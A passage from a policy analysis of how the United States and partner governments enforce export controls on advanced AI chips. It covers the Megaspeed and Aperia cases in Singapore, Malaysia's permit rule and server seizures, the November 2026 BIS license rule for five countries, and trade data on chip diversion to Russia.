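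The allies' other powers are narrower still. Most can restrict an unlisted item based on its use only if that use is military or involves weapons of mass destruction. They restrict services only if they contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and unlike the United States, they don't count work on advanced Chinese chips as such a contribution. Some reach similar results through other laws. South Korea has used an industrial secrets act to stop companies from transferring technology to China, and Taiwan restricts the work its citizens may do for Chinese chip firms.

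Two countries can also control the same item but treat license applications differently. The United States generally presumes it will refuse licenses to export controlled chips to China, while Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not presume refusal under its new equipment controls.

An ally that fails to stop a shipment may lack the authority, the capacity or the will to do so, and each problem needs a different remedy. The EU has a gap in authority that more customs officers would not close. It can't put a Chinese AI company on an export blacklist, and it could sanction one only if all the member governments agreed.

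The slow rollout of Dutch and Japanese equipment controls suggests a lack of political will more than a lack of legal authority. Japan based its controls on a 1949 law, and the Dutch used a power they already had under EU law. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. CSIS acknowledges that clumsy American diplomacy may explain some of the delay.

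According to CSIS, every ally it surveyed had the power to put advanced AI chips on its own control list. Any of these allies that has not done so therefore cannot convincingly cite a lack of power as the reason.

Capacity is the hardest of the three to judge from statutes. A customs service may have the right rule for AI chips but no staff who can recognize them. Training and money help then.

### Megaspeed

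Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore, is the main test of how two governments with different laws handle the same suspect. The US Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and began investigating the company in 2024 for possible export control violations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month.

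In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service had separately opened an investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about servers they had bought. No foreign government had asked for the investigation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The companies had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to their declarations.

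For about four months, Singapore and the United States were both investigating Megaspeed. Singapore did not know of the American interest until 24 June 2025, when BIS officers carried out an end-use check at the company and met its chief executive, Alice Huang.

The governments describe that day differently. According to the US government, BIS agents made the check "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Huang. The Singaporean ministry calls it a "voluntary" check by BIS and says the police interviewed Huang the same day for their own investigation. Both accounts can be true, but if the check was voluntary, Megaspeed could legally have refused to let the BIS agents in. Only the Singapore police could impound Huang's passport, which they did under Singapore's criminal procedure code.

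After the check, the US Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police needed evidence from Supermicro, the American server maker, but found the company's cooperation limited. The police and prosecutors asked American officials for help on 7 July 2025. From September the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, but by November 2026 Singapore had received little help.

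This reverses the usual complaint that foreign agencies are slow to respond to Washington's requests. The Justice Department may have had a good reason for holding back. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in a different smuggling case, and they may not have wanted to release evidence about the company while preparing that case. Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate but said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

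The delay still had a drawback. In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day. Neither government's statement mentions an American request to arrest or extradite her, and the American statement mentions no charge that could have supported one.

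The case became international news in November 2026 after reports alleging an affair between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports that American intelligence authorities suspect Alice Huang of having worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. These reports drew attention to Megaspeed, but they are not evidence of where any server went.

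On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason for the decision, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in the diversion of advanced chips. BIS can meet that standard without proving that any server moved, and it does not state in the rule that a diversion occurred. The companies now need a license for anything covered by American export law, and BIS will presume that it should refuse.

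American officials say Megaspeed may have broken export controls by helping to move Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says its business was lawful and that Huang left in August 2025. It has also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An audit that matched serial numbers to machines would be good evidence of whether chips are missing, provided someone other than Megaspeed chose the auditor.

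### How Singapore prosecutes

Singapore's home affairs ministry has said that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but Singapore does prosecute people who lie to get around them. The main offense is fraud by false representation, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

The first prosecutions concern executives of the Aperia Group, not Megaspeed. Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three of them falsely told the server suppliers Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user (Сизов, 2026, *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia*). Prosecutors have not accused the suppliers or Nvidia of wrongdoing.

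Singapore first charged two of the executives, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, in February 2025, along with a Chinese national, Li Ming. It charged the third executive, Jenny Lim, in April 2026 and added more charges that July, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026). Four companies also faced charges in July, by which time the authorities had seized S$56 million in assets, according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). One money laundering charge against Wei involves a house that cost S$55 million. Wei has pleaded not guilty.

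In November, Singapore extended the case further down the supply chain, charging a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, in connection with 917 servers. Police allege that the companies obtained the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Shi faces 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by the companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Prosecutors seem to be arguing that Aperia got the servers by fraud, which would make them criminal proceeds when the next buyer acquired them. If a court accepts this argument, Singapore can pursue buyers who never spoke to Dell or Supermicro.

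Prosecutors can win a fraud case without proving that the servers reached China, or even that they contained restricted chips. They need to prove that the buyer knowingly made a false statement to the supplier. But the supplier's records and witnesses may be in the United States, which helps explain why Singapore kept asking about Supermicro. Fraud law also doesn't cover buyers who didn't lie.

No court is known to have ruled on any of the main allegations by early December 2026.

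| Allegation | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed helped move restricted chips to China | American officials, as a suspicion | On the Entity List; no known charge; Megaspeed says its business was lawful |
| Companies including Megaspeed made false declarations in Singapore | Singapore police, as a suspicion | Investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues |
| Alice Huang gave police information she knew to be inaccurate | Singapore police | Stern warning, no trial |
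| Aperia executives lied about end users | Singapore prosecutors | Charged; Wei denies it |
| Two companies laundered criminal proceeds in the form of 917 servers | Singapore prosecutors | Charged in November 2026 |

None of the six people still under investigation in the Megaspeed case has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The police can question them only if other governments help or the suspects return voluntarily.

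Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government was working with Washington on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He also mentioned information sharing, but gave no details of either. His wording suggests that American officials would enforce American rules and Singapore would make that easier. This might mean quicker consent for end-use checks and an agreed route for obtaining customs and company records. It would not let an American agent search an office by force. Wong was also asked whether Washington had helped enough with Singapore's own inquiry, and said that not all the information Singapore had asked for "was forthcoming".

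Teo had met the US deputy secretary of state, Chris Landau, earlier that month, and they agreed to stay in contact. That is a modest result after more than a year of requests. A mechanism will be more useful to Singapore if it gives the police a named American contact and a date by which to expect an answer.

### Malaysia's permit rule and seizures

Malaysia, unlike Singapore, has made the unapproved shipment itself an offense. Since July 2025, anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit. The rule covers exports, goods in transit and goods that change planes or ships there, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia introduced the rule under American pressure, but its customs officers enforce it as Malaysian law.

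Customs officers have used the rule at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that a trader had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). On 15 October they intercepted another 30, worth about $12.2 million, under a similar false description. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another, and customs officials declined to name either.

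Without the permit rule, the officers could have penalized the false description, but they would have had a weaker reason to keep servers that were only being transferred between flights. The officers linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. The two seizures are good evidence that the rule works when officers inspect the right shipment. The seizures totaled 102 servers, about a ninth of the number in the latest Singapore charges.

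The rule applies only when chips leave Malaysia. The country requires no license to import them, and its data centers don't have to disclose their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia therefore has a commercial reason to police exports more strictly than remote use. Nvidia goes further than the government by requiring its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

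The government was slower to act on Megaspeed. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry said nobody had cleared the company, and that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again. On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal reexports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

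Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. Singapore says it sought information from "other destination jurisdictions", and it knew the servers had gone to Malaysia. It may have asked Malaysia informally, or asked some other country. If one government waits for a formal request while another thinks it has already asked, a year can pass without progress. Some of the servers may also have left Malaysia before its permit rule took effect in July 2025, in which case their export would not have broken that rule.

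### When American policy moves

Partners also have to keep up with changes in US export controls. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for exports of some AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. It had previously reviewed them under a presumption of denial.

A Malaysian official might reasonably ask why customs should seize a server bound for Shenzhen if BIS might license the same chip for a buyer there. BIS can answer that a license lets it choose the buyer and set conditions, and that smuggling evades both controls. Governments routinely enforce similar licensing rules for medicines and weapons. The answer is sound, but it is less likely to persuade a foreign government than the claim that no such chip should reach China. Licensing also makes the evidence harder to assemble, because investigators now have to establish that nobody had a license for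 that particular shipment.

In May 2026 BIS gave notice that Chinese-owned firms outside China also need licenses for advanced chips. Whether a shipment is illegal then depends on who owns the buyer, which an officer can't learn from the crate or its destination. Malaysia's permit rule doesn't apply if a Chinese-owned firm runs unlicensed servers in Johor, because the servers haven't left the country.

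The three countries' laws overlap only in part:

| Conduct | United States | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer in Singapore lies to the server maker, then sends the servers to China through Malaysia without permission | Export offense, and possibly fraud | Fraud | Offense if they leave without a permit |
| The same route, but nobody lies | Export offense | Probably none | Offense if they leave without a permit |
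| A Chinese-owned firm runs unlicensed servers in Johor | Export offense | None | Probably none |
| A Chinese company rents computing time in Johor | May need a license since November 2026 | None | None known |

Ownership rules have also changed at short notice. BIS published a rule on affiliates of listed companies on 30 September 2025, then suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The rule had applied for about six weeks. A bank or customs service abroad that had begun to screen for such affiliates would have finished building its system at about the time the rule was suspended.

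Countries can still cooperate when their laws differ, but a request must meet a higher standard to be useful. If BIS wants Malaysia to hold a shipment, it should identify the servers, explain which American rule applied on the date of sale, and confirm that no license covers them. It should also point to the missing permit or false declaration that breaks Malaysian law, because the officer at the airport can act on that alone.

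## License requirements as pressure on transit countries

Malaysian customs officers need a breach of Malaysian law to hold a server, but BIS can block the sale before the server leaves its maker by refusing the seller a license. The United States can therefore make a country's supply of chips depend on how well it prevents diversion, an approach called conditional access. Unlike the members of the E5, who help one another voluntarily, a government under conditional access helps because its data centers might otherwise run short of chips.

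Governments have used export controls to press transit countries to help stop diversion. In 2026 the EU banned sending certain machine tools and communications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. BIS sets 60-day deadlines for governments that block end-use checks, though the penalties fall on individual companies. In November 2026 the United States extended this approach to AI chips and applied it to five whole countries.

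### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule has legal force before the public has commented on it. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS will have to administer the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

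Sellers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them to a new user inside one of those countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

A seller needs no license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, provided the seller reports the transaction. The exemption doesn't cover companies from allied countries. A seller needs a license to supply a British or Australian cloud company building a data center in Johor, just as it would for a Malaysian company, even though Britain and Australia belong to the E5.

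BIS also wrote that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and would consider several penalties:

- **Import restrictions.** These could hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).
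- **New license requirements for advanced chips.** This mainly threatens countries that are not yet among the five.
- **A lower status in the American export control system.** BIS sorts countries into groups, and exporters to a less trusted group can use fewer exceptions from licensing.
- **Action against firms.** BIS can put them on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. It moved to list Megaspeed and six other companies within a week of the rule taking effect.

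The word "consider" does not commit the department to act, which leaves room for bargaining but makes it hard for a government to judge how likely it is to face license requirements.

### Three buyers in Malaysia

Suppose three companies in Johor each order 400 servers, with eight Nvidia A100 chips in each server. Each chip scores 4,992 on BIS's measure of processing performance, so a server scores about 40,000 and each company's order about 16 million.

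The first buyer is a cloud company with Malaysian owners. Until 19 November, an American maker could ship servers to it without a license unless the maker knew of a forbidden use or user. Now the maker must apply for one first, and BIS can ask who owns the buyer, where the servers will be installed and who will rent them. If the cloud company later sells 50 of them to another Malaysian firm, that sale needs a license too. BIS now has a chance to check the buyer's claims before the servers ship, though a dishonest buyer can lie in an application as easily as to the maker.

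The second buyer is the subsidiary of an American company. The maker can ship its order without a license and report the sale.

The third buyer has a Chinese parent. BIS already required a license for sales to such companies, so the rule hardly changes the purchase. It does restrict renting the same machines from the first buyer, which was the obvious way around a refusal. BIS had held since 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Under the new rule, chips for a data center anywhere in the world need a license if the seller knows that the site will provide more than 12 million points of performance to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. That limit equals the performance of 300 of the 400 servers.

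| Buyer | Buying 400 servers before the rule | Buying them now | Renting out more than 300 to Chinese companies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian cloud company | No license | License | License |
| American company's subsidiary | No license | No license, but the seller reports | License |
| Chinese-owned company | License | License | License |

A site also needs a license if it starts renting to Chinese companies on this scale after it receives the chips. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that operate as one linked system. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 300 servers at each of several unconnected sites without reaching the limit at any of them.

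### The case for pressure

A government that polices diversion pays for the enforcement officers and may lose customers, while much of the benefit goes to the United States. Malaysia has a lot to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and about half of its data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

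The threat of losing access to chips can give a country a financial reason to police diversion. A hypothetical country earns $2 billion a year from data centers, and strict policing would drive away operators who account for $100 million of that. Without outside pressure, the country earns more by not policing strictly. But if lax policing carries a 6 percent chance each year that Washington will cut off the chips and end the whole business, the expected loss is $120 million, more than the $100 million lost through strict policing. This works only if policing lowers the risk. A government that expects the same treatment whatever it does has no financial reason to give up the $100 million.

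John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). In his statement, he discussed remote access but did not defend the choice of five countries.

Malaysia's conduct since then fits the argument for pressure fairly well. Earlier in November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had seen no credible evidence against Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, but on 18 November he said data center operators should comply with the American rule. By 1 December the government had ordered operators across 117 approved data center projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven newly blacklisted companies.

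The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Johari's ministry had changed its position three days before BIS released the rule, and customs officers had been seizing servers since June. The order to data centers was also a response to the Entity List, which would have worried their operators even without a new license requirement. American pressure probably sped Malaysia up, but the license requirement was only one part of that pressure.

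### Objections and replies

The rule treats governments that were already helping the same as any others. Singapore had let BIS inspect Megaspeed in 2025 and charged several people with fraud over AI servers. Malaysia had made it an offense to send the chips out without a permit.

One reply is that BIS chose the countries for their risk, and that chips can be diverted through a busy hub however good its police are. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the chips went straight to buyers elsewhere and never entered Singapore, so the gap doesn't measure diversion, but it does mean that sales records are a poor guide to where chips end up. Even so, a license requirement that ignores a government's enforcement efforts gives that government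 little reason to do more.

BIS also has to process the applications. If each of Malaysia's 117 projects needed four licenses a year, BIS would receive 468 more applications, an increase of less than 2 percent on the 30,500 it handled in 2025. Checking them properly would be harder, because a single visit to each project would more than triple the 54 end-use checks that BIS made before shipment in fiscal 2025. Without such visits, BIS would rely largely on what applicants wrote.

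The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, a concern that The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) raised on the day the rule took effect. Thailand's investment board expects little harm, partly because the country's main digital investors are American (Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026)), but that doesn't help Thai cloud companies that compete with them.

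A reasonable argument for the exemption is that American investigators can demand records from a parent company in Texas and fine it, but have less power over a parent in Bangkok. But smugglers have allegedly used American front companies before, including the Florida company Janford Realtor, and the exemption gives them a new reason to do so. BIS will need to check that the parent named in a report is a real business that actually controls the buyer.

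A buyer who faces a long wait might also turn to Chinese chips. The United States would then lose the sale and any chance to inspect the machines. BIS's 2025 warning about some Huawei chips makes switching riskier for a data center that also wants Nvidia's products. Three weeks is too short to tell whether buyers are switching.

Investors had begun to hesitate before the rule came out. Teoh reported on 13 November that, according to banking executives, about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia had stalled. The inquiries into Megaspeed and the expectation of new controls were presumably enough to worry lenders, so the figure can't measure the effect of the rule.

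### What the listed countries have said

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could manage the effect on chips that only pass through, and was more concerned about chips that local companies use. The government has asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for this access. Wong also offered to facilitate American checks, though Singapore had facilitated them before the rule existed.

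Malaysia has accepted some American demands and resisted others. In The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026), Johari asked how the licenses would work and what the rule meant for data centers that serve third parties. Malaysian companies also needed clearer guidance and support, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

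Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His account doesn't seem to fit the November rule, whose country licenses cover chips going into Malaysia, so he may have been describing another part of the trade talks.

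Thai officials have mostly been calm. The commerce ministry stressed that the rule was a licensing requirement, not a ban, and that only 0.7 percent of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States (Bangkokbiznews, 18 November 2026). That figure understates the rule's reach, because Nvidia's chips need a license even when they arrive from Taiwan. The finance ministry expected some delay in obtaining chips but thought the rule would help bring order to Thai data centers, according to the Thai outlet Posttoday (2026).

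The Thai think tank TDRI was more worried. It warned that data center projects worth 750 billion baht could be affected, and said the risk depended on how much a project relies on the technology and how close it is to Chinese companies (Bangkokbiznews, 4 December 2026).

Brazil's government is assessing the impact of the license requirements, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The requirements could affect private data centers and the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes BIS for never explaining why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém. If that guess is right, Brazil's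 government can't be sure whether the United States wants better customs work or different investors.

### Getting off the list

BIS's summary of the rule explains how the commerce secretary can add a country, but gives no test, procedure or deadline for removing one. It also does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. BIS is not known to have published removal criteria elsewhere. Thailand's commerce ministry was still asking for clarity on the rule's criteria and exemptions.

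The rule's main weakness as an instrument of pressure is that it does not specify what Malaysia and Thailand must do, or by when. Under the 2022 policy on end-use checks, governments knew they had to admit inspectors and how many days they had to do so. BIS could set conditions without giving up much discretion, for example by promising to review a country's place on the list once the country records who imports advanced chips, allows end-use checks within 60 days and punishes unapproved reexports. Malaysia already meets the last condition, at least on paper.

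On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who imported the chips, and asked Washington for a list. Applications for the new licenses will provide much of that information, since each should identify the buyer. American law normally keeps license applications confidential. BIS can probably share the names in confidence, but The News International reports that Malaysia would use them to track shipments in a public registry. Malaysia could also collect the names itself by requiring importers to register. It would need to do so anyway to learn about chips that American companies import under the exemption.

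No amendment to the rule is known as of 6 December 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the limit on remote computing and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for industry. Data centers that were already providing Chinese companies with more remote computing than the limit allows have until mid-February to obtain a license.

Governments are also negotiating directly. Anwar said on 6 December that Malaysia was "still negotiating", that tens of thousands of workers could be affected, and that he was seeking a common position among the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)). Four of the five listed countries belong to ASEAN and would have more bargaining power together. But Singapore is also discussing its own arrangements with BIS,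 and if it secured an exemption first, the others would have less reason to hold out for a joint deal.

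## Evidence on whether cooperation reduces diversion

The license requirement for the five countries is only weeks old, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Evidence on whether cooperation reduces diversion comes mostly from the controls on chip exports to Russia. Allied governments have had these in place since early 2022, so economists have several years of trade data to study.

### What would count as success

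A partnership can succeed without stopping every shipment. In the invented case of the 10,000 microcontrollers, enforcement would have achieved something if only 6,000 had reached the drone plant, if the plant had paid $8 each instead of $4, if the chips had arrived six months late, or if the plant had needed to redesign its drone around a worse chip.

Some of these outcomes would hurt Russia much more than others. If a drone costs $100,000 to build and contains $200 worth of chips, doubling the price of the chips adds only 0.2 percent to its cost, but six months without one essential chip could stop the production line. Customs forms record values and weights, so researchers know much more about amounts and prices than about delays.

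Seizures, which agencies often publish, are a poor measure of success. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 crates a year and customs officers stop 50. If officers stop 100 the next year, they may have become twice as good at finding crates, in which case 900 got through, or the smugglers may have sent 2,000, in which case 1,900 got through. A fall in seizures, like HMRC's since 2023, is just as ambiguous, because the best result, a smuggler giving up, produces no seizure. So even if the E5's tips led to seizures, as it claims, that would not show that fewer chips reached Russia.

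### The claim of a 70 percent fall

In January 2023, Axelrod told an audience in Toronto that global chip exports to Russia had fallen by about 70 percent since the invasion and had stayed down. He said this had left Russian companies without the chips they needed for missiles and tanks. He did not say what data the figure was based on.

Reuters had found the opposite a month earlier. The declared value of chip imports in Russian customs records had risen sharply since the invasion, according to Cyprus Mail's *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022). The Commerce Department replied that it had analyzed different data. The Institute of International Finance, a financial industry trade group, also found an increase in Russia's chip imports, to $2.45 billion in the first nine months of 2022 from $1.8 billion a year earlier, according to South China Morning Post's *Stymied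 by the West, Russia is getting critical semiconductors from mainland China* (2023). The think tank Silverado's estimate fell in between, with monthly imports from October to January at half the prewar median or more, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia is importing Western weapons technology, bypassing sanctions*.

The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of records. Researchers can use either other countries' reported sales to Russia, collected in the UN's Comtrade database, or Russia's own import records, which they now have to obtain unofficially. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, used both for the four chip codes in tier 1 of the high-priority list. In the exporters' reports, sales in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of their pre-invasion level. In the Russian records, imports rose from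 a usual $50–150 million a month to almost $300 million in December 2022. They fell to about $200 million a month in the first half of 2023, then returned to nearly $300 million that December.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia circumvented sanctions* (2024) reports Bloomberg's figure for the first nine months of 2023 as $1.7 billion. This is about $190 million a month, which supports the Russian records.

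Exporters' reports can miss chip sales to Russia. Hong Kong became the largest source of Russia's tier 1 chips, but a Hong Kong official told the South China Morning Post that the city's export data leaves out the final destination of re-exports. Governments under American pressure also have a motive to hide sales to Russia. Russian records have problems too, including possible manipulation, but importers have less reason to invent purchases than exporters have to hide sales.

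Axelrod's 70 percent figure was therefore close to what exporters reported. His conclusion that Russian companies had run out of chips did not follow from that figure and conflicts with Russian import records.

### How far imports recovered

The most detailed study of the wider list is *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock et al., 2024), a joint project of the KSE Institute and an international working group on sanctions. Bilousova and colleagues used Russian records of individual transactions to track goods under the 45 codes then on the high-priority list and a broader set of inputs they considered critical to Russia's military industry.

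| Period | High-priority goods, monthly average | Broader set, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $0.88 billion | $2.22 billion |

The controls had a large effect for about five months, until Russian buyers found new suppliers. That period is the closest thing in the trade data to a measure of how long the controls delayed those buyers.

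The last row is the study's ten-month totals divided by ten. Bilousova and colleagues give a 2023 average of $932 million for high-priority goods, a fall of 10 percent, but the $932 million seems to be the average for the whole recovery since August 2022. Their total for 2023 implies a fall of about 16 percent.

Even the 16 percent drop depends on which months are included in the earlier average. Russia stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion of high-priority goods a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without those three months, the earlier average falls to about $890 million a month, almost the same as in 2023, the second year of the war. Russian weapons makers wanted far more of these goods by then, so the controls may still have held imports below what Russia would otherwise have bought.

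The KSE Institute's newer work looks much more favorable to the controls. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that the value of Russia's high-priority imports had been down by more than half for an extended period. But Russian records became incomplete after 2023, so the researchers had to rely on exporters' reports. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of these goods in 2023, does not report. Risinger and colleagues expect their method to undercount, and suspect that China and Hong Kong account for much of the shortfall. Much of the change from 16 percent to more than half may come from the change of source, so it can't be read as progress since 2023.

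### New routes and new brands

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) estimates that the embargo cut direct EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93 percent, based on a comparison of restricted and unrestricted exports to Russia and to other countries from 2019 to 2024. The indirect routes by which these goods still reach Russia now matter more for enforcement. Bilousova and colleagues traced Russia's high-priority imports from January to October 2023 back through four stages.

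| Stage of the supply chain | Share in countries that control exports to Russia |
|---|---|
| Headquarters of the producer | At least 43.9% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% |
| Place of final dispatch to Russia | 4.8% |

Sellers in China and Hong Kong made 69 percent of the final sales. The table is discouraging for a partnership built around customs services. If a Texas company has a chip made in Malaysia and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, the chip may never pass through a port in any E5 country. Tips between the five governments' border officers would not help in that case, although the governments can still press the Texas company to choose its distributors carefully.

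*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the lost trade Russia had replaced. It used Russian import records through 2023 that include the trademark on the goods, so it could track Western brands even when the goods were made in China. It compared how imports of different brands of the same product changed over time. If imports of a Western brand of pump fell by 60 percent while imports of a Chinese brand fell by 10 percent, the 50-point difference is a first estimate of the effect of sanctions, because a general fall in demand for pumps would have hit both brands.

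Direct sales of Western brands fell by about 70 percent. For industrial and dual-use goods, sales through intermediaries in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost trade, and a switch to neutral brands replaced another 23 to 40 percent. Roughly half of the lost trade was therefore never replaced. The gap between Western and neutral brands overstates the loss to Western sellers, because when a Russian factory replaces a German pump with a Chinese one, German sales fall and Chinese sales rise.

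These records leave out most trade through Russia's customs union with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same economists, covers some of it. A truck might leave Germany with papers for Kazakhstan, drive into Russia on the way and never come out. The paper found that goods that disappeared this way made up about half of the abnormal exports from the EU and Britain to Russia's neighbors. Export officers can address this method fairly easily by questioning any route that crosses Russia.

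Ito looked for rerouting by checking whether the products a country bought from the EU were the same ones it sold to Russia, and found a weak link. For most countries and groups of goods, a 1 percent rise in imports from the EU went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.03 percent in exports to Russia. For high-priority goods, the link was stronger in Turkey (0.08 percent) and India (0.09 percent). Ito concluded that Russia had mostly found other suppliers and obtained only a little through re-exports of EU goods. The test can't detect an American chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong to Moscow, because no EU exporter is involved.

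Russia could replace a German bearing with a Chinese one, but it mostly kept buying the same chips through different sellers. In the period that Kossek and Stewart studied, Chinese chipmakers supplied less than 10 percent of Russia's tier 1 imports by value, and most of the rest carried American or allied brands. Better enforcement can therefore achieve more for chips than for most other goods on the list.

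### What Russia pays

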